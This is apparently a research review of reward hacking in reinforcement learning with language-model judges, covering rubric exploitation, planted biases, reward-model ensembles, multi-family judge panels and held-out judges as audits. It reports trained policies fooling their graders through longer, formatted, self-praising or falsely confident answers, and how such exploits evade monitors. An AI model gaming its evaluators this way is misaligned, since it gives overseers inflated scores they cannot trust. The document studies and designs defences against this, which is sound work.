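By the end of training against GPT-4o-mini, most of the criteria it newly credited were rejected by all three panel judges. The panel's overall score improved much less than GPT-4o-mini's and then levelled off. When the medical run was repeated with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rejected share rose by a similar amount, about 25 percentage points.

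GPT-5.4, which rejected every criterion counted here, comes from the same developer as GPT-4o-mini, so catching these errors didn't require a judge from a different family. A much stronger judge from the same developer can therefore detect many exploits that fool a weaker one, but Liu and colleagues' results show that a developer can't rely on this.

Mahmoud and colleagues also don't count a bad answer as exploitation if it fools the training judge and at least one panel judge. At the end, at least one panel judge accepted 35% of new medical credits, which may include real improvements, exploits that transferred and disagreements about the criteria. The share that every panel judge rejected is therefore a conservative estimate of exploitation, but it doesn't measure transfer. The panel's overall score levelled off, which is better evidence that transfer was limited.

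Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against about 3,200 expert labels in each field. They measured agreement by macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. The panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, compared with 76.3 and 74.5 for GPT-4o-mini. gpt-oss-120b nearly matched the panel, at 80.2 and 80.1. These results support the panel's general competence, but they don't show whether optimised answers could fool it, because the labelled answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from policies trained to satisfy a judge.

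gpt-oss-120b held up much better here than in Liu and colleagues' experiment, even though the policies trained directly against it. The rubrics may explain this, because a refusal would satisfy few criteria that ask for specific content. These runs also lasted fewer than 500 steps, while gpt-oss-120b's scores in the other experiment took 700 to 1,000 steps to rise quickly. The two studies used different training settings, so their step counts are only roughly comparable.

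Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. The training judges credited criteria that an answer met only in part (36%), treated something unstated as stated (35%) or accepted a related claim in place of the required one (29%). GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. The researchers interpret this as a general limitation of rubric grading. However, both judges come from OpenAI, and the panel had by definition rejected all of these criteria, so these examples can't show that the same errors would fool other families.

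### The same panel without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues also asked the three panel judges to compare the policy's answers before and after training. In the medical run against gpt-oss-120b, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when they judged without it.

The judges and the answers were the same, so the difference in instructions caused the reversal. Without the rubric, the judges rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The answers had grown to 2.8 times their original length. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults.

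In this case, adding a judge from another family would have helped little if it had used the same rubric. Judges from all three families scored the trained answers as meeting more of the criteria, and those scores were probably correct. The policy had exploited the rubric itself, so judges using it would overrate the answers even if they had different weaknesses. A held-out judge therefore needs different instructions as well as different training.

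It's less certain how much worse the answers really became. When judging without the rubric, the judges were told to consider conciseness and pay special attention to false claims, both of which count against long answers. No human raters compared the same pairs.

This run looks better on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written criteria. The policy's score rose and then stayed near its peak, while the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini lost a quarter of its gain after step 200. But GPT-4.1 graded the answers against the criteria, and 76% of the criteria's weight rewarded answers for including things, as the training rubrics did. HealthBench could therefore miss some of the same faults as those rubrics.

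Each configuration had only one training run, so these results don't show how much the outcome varies between runs.

### Planting a known bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to the reward so that they wouldn't have to guess what the policy was exploiting. One Qwen3.5-27B judge graded answers against a rubric, and a second judge based on the same model gave a bonus for a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on the combined score and used the rubric score alone to estimate quality.

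The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. We can't tell from these runs whether natural exploits transfer between judge families, because the researchers placed the bias in the bonus and used one model for both judges.

One policy learned to praise its own answers while training on instruction-following tasks. It scored 23.7 on IFBench, where a program checks whether answers follow the instructions, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. But it scored higher than the other policy on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers, by 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the exploit may have matched the preferences of Arena-Hard's judge.

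However, a two-point difference could easily be noise, and self-praise had the opposite effect in the medical setting, where the self-praising policy scored 8.5 on Arena-Hard and the policy trained without the bonus scored 10.6.

Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each feature was associated with good answers early in training. Features that were about as common in good answers as in bad ones became exploits within 68 to 116 steps. Self-praise, which was more common in bad answers, took 460 and 478 steps. If natural biases behave similarly, policies may first exploit features that resemble quality, and judges from other families may reward those features too, but nobody has tested this.

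### When a rough answer key exposed the exploit

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, came across an exploit while training models to answer short factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one and supplied the reward. In one of 16 runs, Qwen3-4B's accuracy as judged by GPT-4o jumped from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA, a set of questions it had never trained on. The jump began around step 400 and lasted a few hundred steps.

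Su then checked whether the answers contained the reference answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o judged 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% passed this check. The post's summary gives 6.7% as a share of the answers judged correct, but its results table gives it as a share of all answers. Of the answers GPT-4o accepted, about 15% passed. Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so much lower than the 95% on the training curve.

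The policy had learned to write longer, more heavily formatted answers. To test whether formatting alone could mislead the judge, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat the starting policy's answers without changing their content. GPT-4o accepted 5.3% of the original answers, 17.3% of those it had reformatted, and 20.0% of those reformatted by GPT-5. But both models may know many of the correct answers and could have corrected some mistakes while rewriting. Su doesn't report how many of the rewritten answers contained the reference answer, so formatting may account for only part of the increase.

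GPT-4o was the only judge in both training and evaluation, and GPT-5 only rewrote answers, so the case doesn't test transfer.

Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt and saw no exploitation in many new runs. This is weak evidence that the new prompt was safer, because the exploit was already rare. If it appears in one run out of 16 on average, 16 new runs would include no cases about 36% of the time. Re-scoring the original answers with the new prompt would have been a more direct test.

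### What people can add without gold labels

Su's check was crude, but it revealed the problem, which GPT-4o's scores could not. Researchers can rarely make even a rough comparison like this for essays and advice, so they need other evidence.

Reading the answers can catch the most obvious cases. Liu and colleagues needed only a small sample, because the policy was refusing requests it should have answered. A long medical answer with a few more false claims is much harder to assess and may need an expert reader.

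Wang and colleagues tested how consistently people recognise exploits. Five of them independently labelled 120 answers without knowing each answer's training step or score. All five gave the same label to 85 of the answers, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring points on a three-point scale. However, the labellers knew which feature to look for, whereas an auditor of an ordinary training run would have to discover it first.

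Comparing answers from different stages of training can help detect exploitation. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that searched training logs for changes in the policy's behaviour, without access to the judges' separate scores. The agent identified exploitation in all six runs, while simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three. Since all six runs contained an exploit, this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

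Mahmoud and colleagues tried a signal that needs no judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the policy learned what the rubric asked for. In all four main runs, the gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, which makes it a promising guide to when to stop training. But the researchers validated it against the panel's rubric scores, so it could miss the loss of quality that those scores missed.

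Human ratings would provide a more independent check. People could rate a random sample of answers from before and after training, without knowing which policy wrote each one, and researchers could then see whether each judge's new approvals matched real improvements. None of these studies did this for judges from several families. Human ratings would be imperfect, since experts disagree about open-ended answers and a persuasive answer can mislead people too, but they would help distinguish real improvements from exploits that fool every judge on the panel.

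## Training or selecting against several judges at once

When a reward combines several judges, a bad answer has to satisfy the combination to earn a high score. This usually reduces exploitation compared with a single judge, but doesn't eliminate it. Policies have learned to exploit rewards that combine judges from three or four model families.

### Five reward models that differ only in their seed

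*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was an early test with five nearly identical judges. All were reward models built from the same pretrained language model and trained on the same preference data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. A much larger reward model supplied the preference labels and also measured the quality of the policy's answers.

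They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The penalty was the variance of the scores times a constant, and a constant of 0.5 worked best in best-of-N selection. The invented scores below show what each rule can catch.

| Answer (invented) | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit that fools one model | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
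| Ordinary good answer | 1.5 from each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Exploit that fools all five | 6 from each | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The exploit that fools one model scores higher than the good answer under the mean, but lower under the two cautious rules. The exploit that fools every model scores highest under all three rules.

In best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. When Coste and colleagues deliberately reversed a quarter of the preference labels, the improvement reached about 75%. Quality never declined under the cautious rules, but with the reversed labels it eventually did when the ensemble averaged its models' scores.

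The decline in quality was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but stopped it only when training also penalised the policy for drifting from its starting point. With these rules, a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, while a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

These results show that averaging or caution can remove errors caused by randomness in training. They provide little evidence about errors that judges share, because all five models learned from the larger model's labels and that model also defined quality. Any mistake they inherited from it would have counted as correct.

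### Different pretraining helps, but some exploits fool every member

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles work better when their members differ more. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, again changing only the seed, which also determined the sample of web text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same data for each task, so they could compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining.

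Reward models shared more errors when they had the same pretraining. In one test, a reward model with 3 billion parameters picked the best of 64 summaries of Reddit posts, and other reward models re-scored its picks. A random summary scored 0.67 on average. The picks scored 2.88 under the model that chose them, 2.63 under models with the same pretraining and 2.35 under models with different pretraining. The first model's score was 0.53 higher than the score from models with different pretraining, and models with the same pretraining reproduced about half of that excess. The test had no gold label, so the increase found under all the models could be real improvement, a shared error or both.

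The next table compares the ensembles on the same summarisation task, using the mean of the members' scores. A larger T5 reward model measured quality. The win rate is the share of prompts on which this model scored the new summary higher than one from the starting policy, and the other columns show the average score it gave after reinforcement learning.

| Reward | Win rate, best of 64, 3B reward models | RL score, 220M reward models, weak drift penalty | Same, stronger penalty |
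|---|---|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3% | −1.78 | −0.40 |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% | −1.31 | −0.39 |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% | −0.82 | −0.37 |

The ensemble of separately pretrained models gave the best result in each column. But with the weak penalty, even that ensemble produced worse summaries than a single model with the stronger penalty, so the policy was still exploiting it. The advantage of separate pretraining was also less consistent for the larger reward models. Under the weak penalty, the two kinds of 3B ensemble scored almost the same, at 2.36 and 2.37, compared with 1.73 for a single model.

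The rule for combining scores mattered less than which models were in the ensemble. For the separately pretrained 3B models, best-of-64 win rates ranged from 88.3% with the lowest score to 90.0% with the mean. Using the lowest score also requires the members' scores to be comparable. A reward model trained on preferences learns only how much better one answer is than another to the same prompt, so each member's scores for that prompt could all be shifted by a different constant. The member with the lowest constant might then always supply the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a training penalty that kept the scores for each pair of answers centred near zero.

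They also looked for exploits that every member rewarded. When they trained a dialogue policy to be helpful, lists rose to about 50% of its answers, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries from a policy trained on human preferences doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. When the reward was for factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensembles rewarded these changes, as their members did.

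Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves to answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so penalizing disagreement among them doesn't help.

The amount of exploitation detected depended on the evaluator. The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members. A prompted PaLM 2 model from Google, which was not trained on those data, revealed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse. A held-out judge that shares training labels with the ensemble can therefore miss some of the exploitation.

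In both studies the ensemble members shared an architecture, a pretraining corpus and preference labels. Judges from different developers usually differ in all three, so they might protect even better. The 2026 experiments were less encouraging, but they used different judges and tasks, so they can't show how much protection the extra variety adds.

### Averaging judges from four families

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics against evaluators from four families. The evaluators were the policy itself, with its current weights, and frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The researchers gave each evaluator the problem, the solution and the final answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The reward was the average log probability of "Yes" across the evaluators.

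When the policy was its own only evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. In much longer runs, accuracy later fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic. Some included assertions that their answer was the only logical conclusion, and others repeated the final answer many times.

Averaging four evaluators' scores made the reward curve smoother, but accuracy on GSM8K still collapsed late in training. Rentschler and Roberts report that the policy returned to reasoning templates that most evaluators endorsed even when the solution was wrong.

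Averaging logarithms is a fairly strict way to combine evaluators. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 0.31. An ordinary average of the probabilities would be 0.75. One firm rejection therefore lowers the reward sharply, so the collapse can't be explained by a rule that simply lets a majority of evaluators outvote the one that disagrees.

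But the policy can gain a lot of reward even if the fourth evaluator still rejects the answer. If that evaluator's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.10, the equivalent shared probability rises from 0.31 to 0.56, although the evaluator still rates the answer as very unlikely to be correct. A rising average reward therefore doesn't show whether the policy fooled all four evaluators, so we would need each evaluator's acceptance rate on the wrong answers.

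Using probabilities as the reward may also explain why a policy that solved over 90% of problems became so much worse. If the reward depended only on whether the evaluators accepted an answer, a correct answer that they all accepted would already earn the maximum. Here, a wrong answer that the evaluators give a probability of 0.99 earns more than a correct one that they give 0.90. Training can then replace correct answers with wrong ones that sound more certain.

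Rentschler and Roberts show that a policy trained against several families of judges at once can exploit their combined reward. They did not re-score the answers with a fifth family, so the experiment does not show whether the exploit would work on a judge outside the ensemble. Giving the evaluator the correct answer on 1% of the prompts largely prevented the collapse and was more effective than adding evaluators.

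### Requiring three families to agree

Zhou used a stricter panel, which accepted an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B all accepted it. In one experiment, the policy trained against the Qwen judge alone, and the panel scored its answers but was not used in training. The panel's false-positive rate rose from 0.438 to 0.552 on seed 0, and from 0.436 to 0.651 on average over three seeds.

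On seed 0 before training, the panel's 44% was well above the 24% expected from independent judges. After training, the difference was much smaller (55% against 47%), because the Qwen and Gemma judges by then rejected hardly anything that Llama accepted.

The panel was little stricter than its Llama member. Llama alone accepted 48.0% of the wrong answers before training and 56.8% after. Requiring the other two judges to agree lowered that rate by only 4.2 percentage points before training and 1.6 after. The panel also accepted correct answers at a rate within about a point of Llama's. In this experiment, a developer would have gained almost nothing by running all three judges instead of Llama alone.

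The panel can't accept an answer that Llama rejects, so Llama's FPR must have averaged at least 0.651 over the three seeds. If it started near 0.48 on every seed, its average fooled fraction was at least 0.33, about twice the 0.17 on seed 0. This assumption is reasonable because the panel's starting FPR was almost the same on seed 0 as on average. Exploits learned against Qwen therefore carried over to Llama more strongly than seed 0 alone suggests, though less strongly than they did to Gemma on that seed.

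Zhou then used the panel's verdict as the training reward. The table compares these runs with runs trained against Qwen alone. The fooled fractions are calculated from the published rates.

| Reward during training | Judge scoring the answers | Test sample | FPR before → after | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | 128 questions, three seeds | 0.65 → 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | Three-family panel | 1,319 questions, seed 0 | 0.438 → 0.552 | 0.20 |
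| Qwen3-4B | Three-family panel | 1,319 questions, three seeds | 0.436 → 0.651 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B (held out) | 1,319 questions, seed 0 | 0.569 → 0.766 | 0.46 |
| Three-family panel | Three-family panel | 128 questions, three seeds | 0.412 → 0.733 | 0.55 |
| Three-family panel | Qwen3-14B (held out) | 128 questions, three seeds | 0.56 → 0.85 | 0.66 |

The panel was somewhat harder to exploit than the single judge. After training, it accepted 73% of the wrong answers, whereas Qwen3-4B accepted 89% when it supplied the reward alone. But the panel also rejected about a fifth of the correct answers. Its discrimination fell from 0.357 to 0.061, almost exactly the single judge's final value, so it ended up just as poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The policy's accuracy did not change.

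The held-out Qwen3-14B judge had a fooled fraction of 0.66 after panel training and 0.46 after single-judge training. We would expect this if exploits that fool several judges are more general. However, the 0.66 comes from 128 questions and three seeds, while the 0.46 comes from the full test set and seed 0, where the effect was weakest. For the panel that only scored answers, including the other two seeds raised the fooled fraction from 0.20 to 0.38, so the choice of seeds alone could explain a difference of this size.

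Even a cleaner comparison would not show whether the policy fools an unrelated judge. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy and one of the panel's members, and it may make similar errors for that reason alone. Zhou would have needed to re-score the panel-trained policy's answers with a judge from an unrelated family, such as Mistral or OLMo.

Zhou's experiment with a Gemma policy is a smaller example of the same problem with unanimity. Zhou trained the policy against its own Gemma judge, then scored its answers with a panel of that judge and Qwen3-4B. On the two re-scored seeds where the policy learned to exploit its judge, the panel's false positive rate rose from 32% to 54% and 61%. Qwen3-4B alone accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers on those seeds, so adding the exploited judge made little difference.

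### Selecting answers with panels of reward models

Afrin and Shihab studied best-of-K selection with panels drawn from five reward models in three families. Three of the models were based on DeBERTa (an older Microsoft language model), one on Gemma and one on Mistral. Two small policies, a SmolLM2 model and a Qwen2.5 model, each wrote up to 32 answers per prompt, and the researchers selected the answer with the highest mean score from the panel. They measured quality with a Llama-based reward model that they kept out of every panel.

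In the table, overstatement is how much higher the panel rated the chosen answer than the Llama judge did. Regret is how much lower the Llama judge scored the chosen answer than the best available answer. Both are in standardised units, for 32 candidates and 200 test prompts. Each cell gives the SmolLM2 policy's result, then the Qwen policy's.

| Panel | Effective number of judges | Overstatement | Regret |
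|---|---|---|---|
| One DeBERTa model | 1.00; 1.00 | 1.19; 1.27 | 1.80; 1.72 |
| Two DeBERTa models, first pair | 1.16; 1.13 | 1.00; 0.87 | 1.72; 1.44 |
| Two DeBERTa models, second pair | 1.10; 1.09 | 1.03; 1.06 | 1.64; 1.63 |
| Two DeBERTa models, Gemma and Mistral | 1.56; 1.49 | 0.80; 0.69 | 1.62; 1.45 |

Going from one judge to four reduced overstatement by 33% for one policy and 46% for the other, but reduced regret by only 10% and 16%. The four-judge panel's scores for the answers it chose were less inflated, but the answers were not much better. Afrin and Shihab estimate that the four judges were equivalent to only about one and a half independent judges.

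The experiment doesn't show whether mixing families helps. Both two-judge panels contain only DeBERTa models, and the four-judge panel adds both new families and more judges. For the Qwen policy, one of the DeBERTa pairs had about the same regret as the four-judge panel. Afrin and Shihab draw no conclusion about single-family or mixed-family panels.

### When a held-out judge defines quality

Measuring quality with the Llama judge is a problem for any study of transfer, because subtracting its score from the panel's cancels any error they share. If an exploit adds 2 points to the panel's score without improving the answer and doesn't fool the Llama judge, the measured overstatement is correctly 2. If it fools the Llama judge equally, the measured overstatement is 0 and the exploit counts as a 2-point improvement in quality.

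Larger panels can look safer than they are if the exploits that fool them are also more likely to fool the held-out judge. Some of the fall in overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 could therefore be due to the larger panel's errors being more like the Llama judge's. The Gemma and Mistral reward models also come from the same publisher, so they may share training data even though they are from different families.

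Afrin and Shihab tested how much the choice of measure matters by comparing two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Mistral, on answers from a larger Qwen policy. On school mathematics, where 37% of the answers were correct, the two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42. Given eight answers to a problem, at least one of them correct, the two models ranked a correct answer first 73% and 66% of the time, compared with 62% for a DeBERTa ensemble.

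On open-ended prompts, the rank correlation between the two models was −0.21, so they tended to prefer opposite answers. The estimated regret of the same selection was 4.0 under one model and 7.3 under the other. A developer who measured quality with either model would get a precise-looking number that depended heavily on the choice of model. Programming problems would have provided another objective check, but the policy solved none of them.

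### A selection test with gold labels

Afrin and Shihab's most reliable comparison used exact answers to school mathematics problems. They formed all 31 possible panels from the five reward models and gave each panel the same 32 candidate answers per problem. The table shows how often the full panel chose a correct answer on 120 test problems under different rules, with counts calculated from the published shares.

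| Rule | Problems with a correct choice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge, chosen on other problems | 9 | 7.5% |
| Mean of five judges | 12 | 10.0% |
| Lowest of five scores | 13 | 10.8% |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 | 10.8% |
| Perfect choice among the candidates | 44 | 36.7% |

The rules differed by only a few problems, and none was reliably better or worse than the plain mean. The full panel beat the five individual judges by an average of 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overrated the answers it chose by less than they did. But it was still a weak selector, failing to pick a correct answer on 32 of the 44 problems that had one.

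This result supports a modest benefit from ensembles, measured against a gold label that no judge could influence. However, the policy was very weak, and only 3% of its answers were correct. The test reports how well each panel chose answers, but not whether a judge outside the panel accepted the panel's wrong choices, so it doesn't measure transfer. Every reward model scored the same candidates, so researchers could measure transfer from the existing data.

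Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn their error estimates into a guarantee about the chosen answers. They used 80 problems to estimate the panel's errors, and in all 855 cases the resulting bound was no tighter than the range of possible scores. They estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

Their only training experiment tested whether it helps to train on the prompts on which the judges disagree most. They trained a Qwen policy with DPO for three rounds, using preferences from the panel's mean score. One set of runs used these high-disagreement prompts, and the other used random prompts. A held-out judge scored the policies trained on high-disagreement prompts higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 on three seeds. The mean difference was 0.023 (95% interval −0.023 to 0.069), so the benefit is uncertain. The panel supplied the preferences in both sets of runs, so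 the experiment can't show whether training against a panel prevents exploitation. Because the held-out judge measured the outcome, an exploit that transferred to it would again have counted as progress.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines training a policy against judges from several families, re-scoring its answers with a judge from a family not used in the panel or the policy, and checking the answers against gold labels. That experiment would show whether adding families to the reward makes exploits more or less likely to fool an unrelated judge.

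A suitable design would use a Qwen policy and judges from four other families, such as Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo. Each family would serve as the auditor in turn, so that the result wouldn't depend on one unusually strict or lenient judge.

| Reward during training | Conditions | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 4, one per family | How well exploits of one judge transfer to each other family |
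| Three judges from different families | 4, leaving out each family in turn | Whether a mixed panel changes transfer to the family left out |
| Three judges from the same family | 4, one per family | Whether variety matters or only the number of judges |
| Gold label | 1 | Whether the training recipe can improve the policy at all |

The rewards would have to be equally strict at the start. A panel that must be unanimous is stricter than its members, so the experimenters should set each panel's threshold to make the panel as a whole accept 80% of correct answers, as Wang did for single judges. Otherwise, they might mistake a panel's general strictness for resistance to exploitation.

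Equal optimisation is harder to arrange. Every run should use the same number of answers and updates, but a panel's scores may vary less than a single judge's and so train the policy more slowly. A panel that only delayed an exploit would then appear to have prevented it. Saving the policy at regular intervals would let the experimenters compare runs at the same KL divergence from the starting policy as well as after the same number of updates. It would also reveal any late collapse like the one Rentschler and Roberts observed.

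At each checkpoint, every judge should score all the answers, and gold labels should identify the wrong ones. The experimenters could then report how often the auditor accepts wrong answers and how often it accepts correct ones. They should also report how often wrong answers fool the training reward and, of those that do, what share also fool the auditor, compared with the same share before training. These last two figures would separate the panel's effect on how common exploits are from its effect on how often they transfer.

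The number of seeds also matters. If fooled fractions varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two conditions with three runs each would have a standard error of 0.12. A difference of 0.20, like the one between Zhou's panel-trained and single-judge results, would then be hard to distinguish from chance. Ten runs per condition would reduce the standard error to 0.07, but the full design would then need 130 training runs. That is a large study, but manageable with policies of one or two billion parameters.

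A much easier first step would be to have a Mistral or OLMo judge grade answers to the same 128 questions from Zhou's existing policies, both those trained against the panel and those trained against Qwen alone, on all three seeds. This would give a first measurement of transfer from a three-family panel to a fourth family, though it wouldn't rotate the families or equalise the optimisation.

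## What this means for ensembles and held-out judges as defences

A developer with judges from several families can combine their scores into the training reward, treat disagreement between them as a warning sign, or keep one judge out of training to audit the policy. The evidence modestly supports using ensembles as rewards and gives less support to using disagreement as a warning sign. A held-out judge can provide good evidence that training has gone wrong but only weak evidence that it has gone well.

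### Ensembles as the training reward

Ensembles help. Rentschler and Roberts got a smoother reward from them, and Zhou's three-family panel accepted far fewer wrong answers than two of its three members did alone. Ensembles should also delay exploitation, because under Afrin and Shihab's bound, a search against a panel can cover more candidates than a search against a single judge before scores are overstated by the same amount.

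With an ensemble, the developer also doesn't have to rely on one judge. Afrin and Shihab used labelled problems to find the best of their five judges, but that judge still overrated the answers it chose by 0.104 more than the five-judge mean did (95% interval 0.067 to 0.144, on the study's common score scale).

A delay is only useful if something stops the training in time. The judges in the reward can't signal when to stop, because their scores keep rising as the policy exploits them. This is a good reason to leave one judge out of the panel, which weakens the panel only slightly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an error correlation of 0.42 for frontier judges. At that correlation, three judges are equivalent to 1.63 independent ones and four are equivalent to 1.77, so the fourth is probably more useful as a held-out check on the policy.

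### Disagreement as an alarm

Disagreement between judges reveals errors that only some of them make, so it can miss an exploit that fools all of them. Zhou's figures show how much a disagreement alarm depends on the choice of judges. The share of answers on which two judges disagree equals the sum of their acceptance rates minus twice the share that both accept. The published rates and correlations limit this share to the following ranges for the policy's wrong answers.

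| Pair of judges | Disagreement before self-play | Disagreement after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B | 17–26% | 34–36% |
| Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-12B | 11–54% | 10–11% |

A developer monitoring disagreement between two judges would have seen it rise for Qwen and Llama but almost certainly fall for Qwen and Gemma, even though Qwen and Gemma were both accepting many more wrong answers than before. Disagreement gave a warning for the first pair because Llama was less susceptible to the exploit, which the developer could not have known in advance.

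Disagreement can also rise for harmless reasons, such as a change of format that one judge scores lower. Afrin and Shihab cite a study of reward models by Gleave and Irving, who found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error.

Disagreement between judges is more useful for choosing which answers people should check, as long as people also check some answers on which the judges agree. A reviewer who looked only at disputed answers would have missed the 581 wrong answers that all three of Zhou's judges accepted.

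### What a held-out judge can show

The more often exploits transfer, the less a rise in the held-out judge's score tells us. Suppose the score rises after 90% of real improvements. If it also rises after 20% of exploits, a rise multiplies the odds of a real improvement by 4.5. If it rises after 70% of exploits, a rise multiplies those odds by only 1.3. The lack of a rise is stronger evidence. It multiplies the odds of an exploit by 8 if 20% of exploits transfer, and by 3 if 70% do.

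In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) caught a failure by auditing a policy with a held-out judge. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to the 1,000 medical prompts in HealthBench-Hard. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. Claude's score then fell while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising, to 72%. In a similar science run, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

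If Claude were too strict or too lenient by a fixed amount, its whole curve would shift up or down, but a rise would not turn into a fall. This argument doesn't cover a judge whose errors change as the policy changes, such as Llama, which increasingly rejected correct answers in Zhou's experiment. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, so they also examined which criteria GPT-4o-mini credited wrongly and how the answers had changed. The answers had become less varied and more like templates, which supports exploitation as the explanation.

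Claude cost about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so using it for every training reward would have been expensive. A periodic audit needs far fewer grades, which makes a stronger judge affordable.

### When the held-out judge agrees

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (October 2026) found a gain under Claude as well as under OpenAI's judges (0.129 and 0.069 respectively), but compared them on only 12 tasks. On the full set of 500 tasks, the gain under the OpenAI judges had a standard deviation of about 0.32 between tasks. If Claude's grades vary about as much, a mean over 12 tasks would have a standard error of about 0.09, so neither gain is clearly different from zero on its own. The gain on all 500 tasks was much better established, at 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107), but it was measured only with the OpenAI judges.

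The study also compared those judges' decisions on single citations with one author's labels. The factual-support judge agreed with the author on 80.0% of decisions and was too lenient in seven of its nine errors. The relevance judge agreed on 77.8% and was too strict in all ten of its errors. The leniency is more worrying because factual support was the lowest-scoring part of the reward and improved the most.

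Part of the reward measured whether the web addresses the agent cited existed in its document collection, which did not depend on a judge's opinion. On 200 held-out tasks, the average score for this rose from 0.83 to 0.91. A blind spot shared by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can't explain that gain, so the gain is better evidence of real improvement than Claude's agreement is, though only for one aspect of the reports.

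### Choosing checkpoints uses up the audit

If developers keep whichever training checkpoint the held-out judge scores highest, that checkpoint's score is unreliable. This is best-of-N selection applied to checkpoints instead of answers.

Noise is one reason the highest score among several checkpoints can be too high. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent random error of 0.02, the highest score overstates the winner's quality by about 0.037 on average. Scoring the winner on new questions removes this bias.

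Testing on new questions doesn't remove the judge's systematic errors. If a checkpoint has learned an exploit that also fools the held-out judge, it will score well on the new questions too, and the developer may have chosen that checkpoint because the exploit raised its score. Changing the training recipe until a policy passes the audit can select for such exploits in the same way.

The prompt-optimisation study shows how large the effect of noise can be. The winning prompt was the best of seven candidates on 24 validation tasks, where it gained 0.202 over the starting prompt. With the same judges, it gained only 0.079 on the 500 new tasks. Nearly half of the winning prompt was memorised training questions and answers, but it gained only 0.090 on those questions. The study therefore attributes the inflated validation score to choosing the best prompt on a small sample with noisy judges,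 not to memorisation.

Tuning the judge has a similar effect. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until the judge matched human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, the judge matched human labels only 51.9% of the time on the full suite of 54 repositories.

A held-out judge can still help decide when to stop training. Stopping Yang and colleagues' medical run near step 240 would probably have produced a better policy than continuing to step 600. But Claude's judgements would then have been used to choose the policy, so the final audit would need another judge or a sample of answers labelled by people.

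### How many answers an audit needs

Before training, the developer should start the audit by choosing the held-out judge, its prompt and its threshold, and measuring how often it accepts right and wrong answers from the starting policy. The same judge then scores each checkpoint's answers to a fixed set of questions, and nobody uses the results to choose a checkpoint or adjust the training.

A small audit can easily miss a real rise in the false-positive rate. In Zhou's experiment, Llama's FPR rose from 0.48 to 0.57. With n wrong answers at each checkpoint, the standard error of that change is

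√(0.48 × 0.52/n + 0.57 × 0.43/n) = √(0.495/n).

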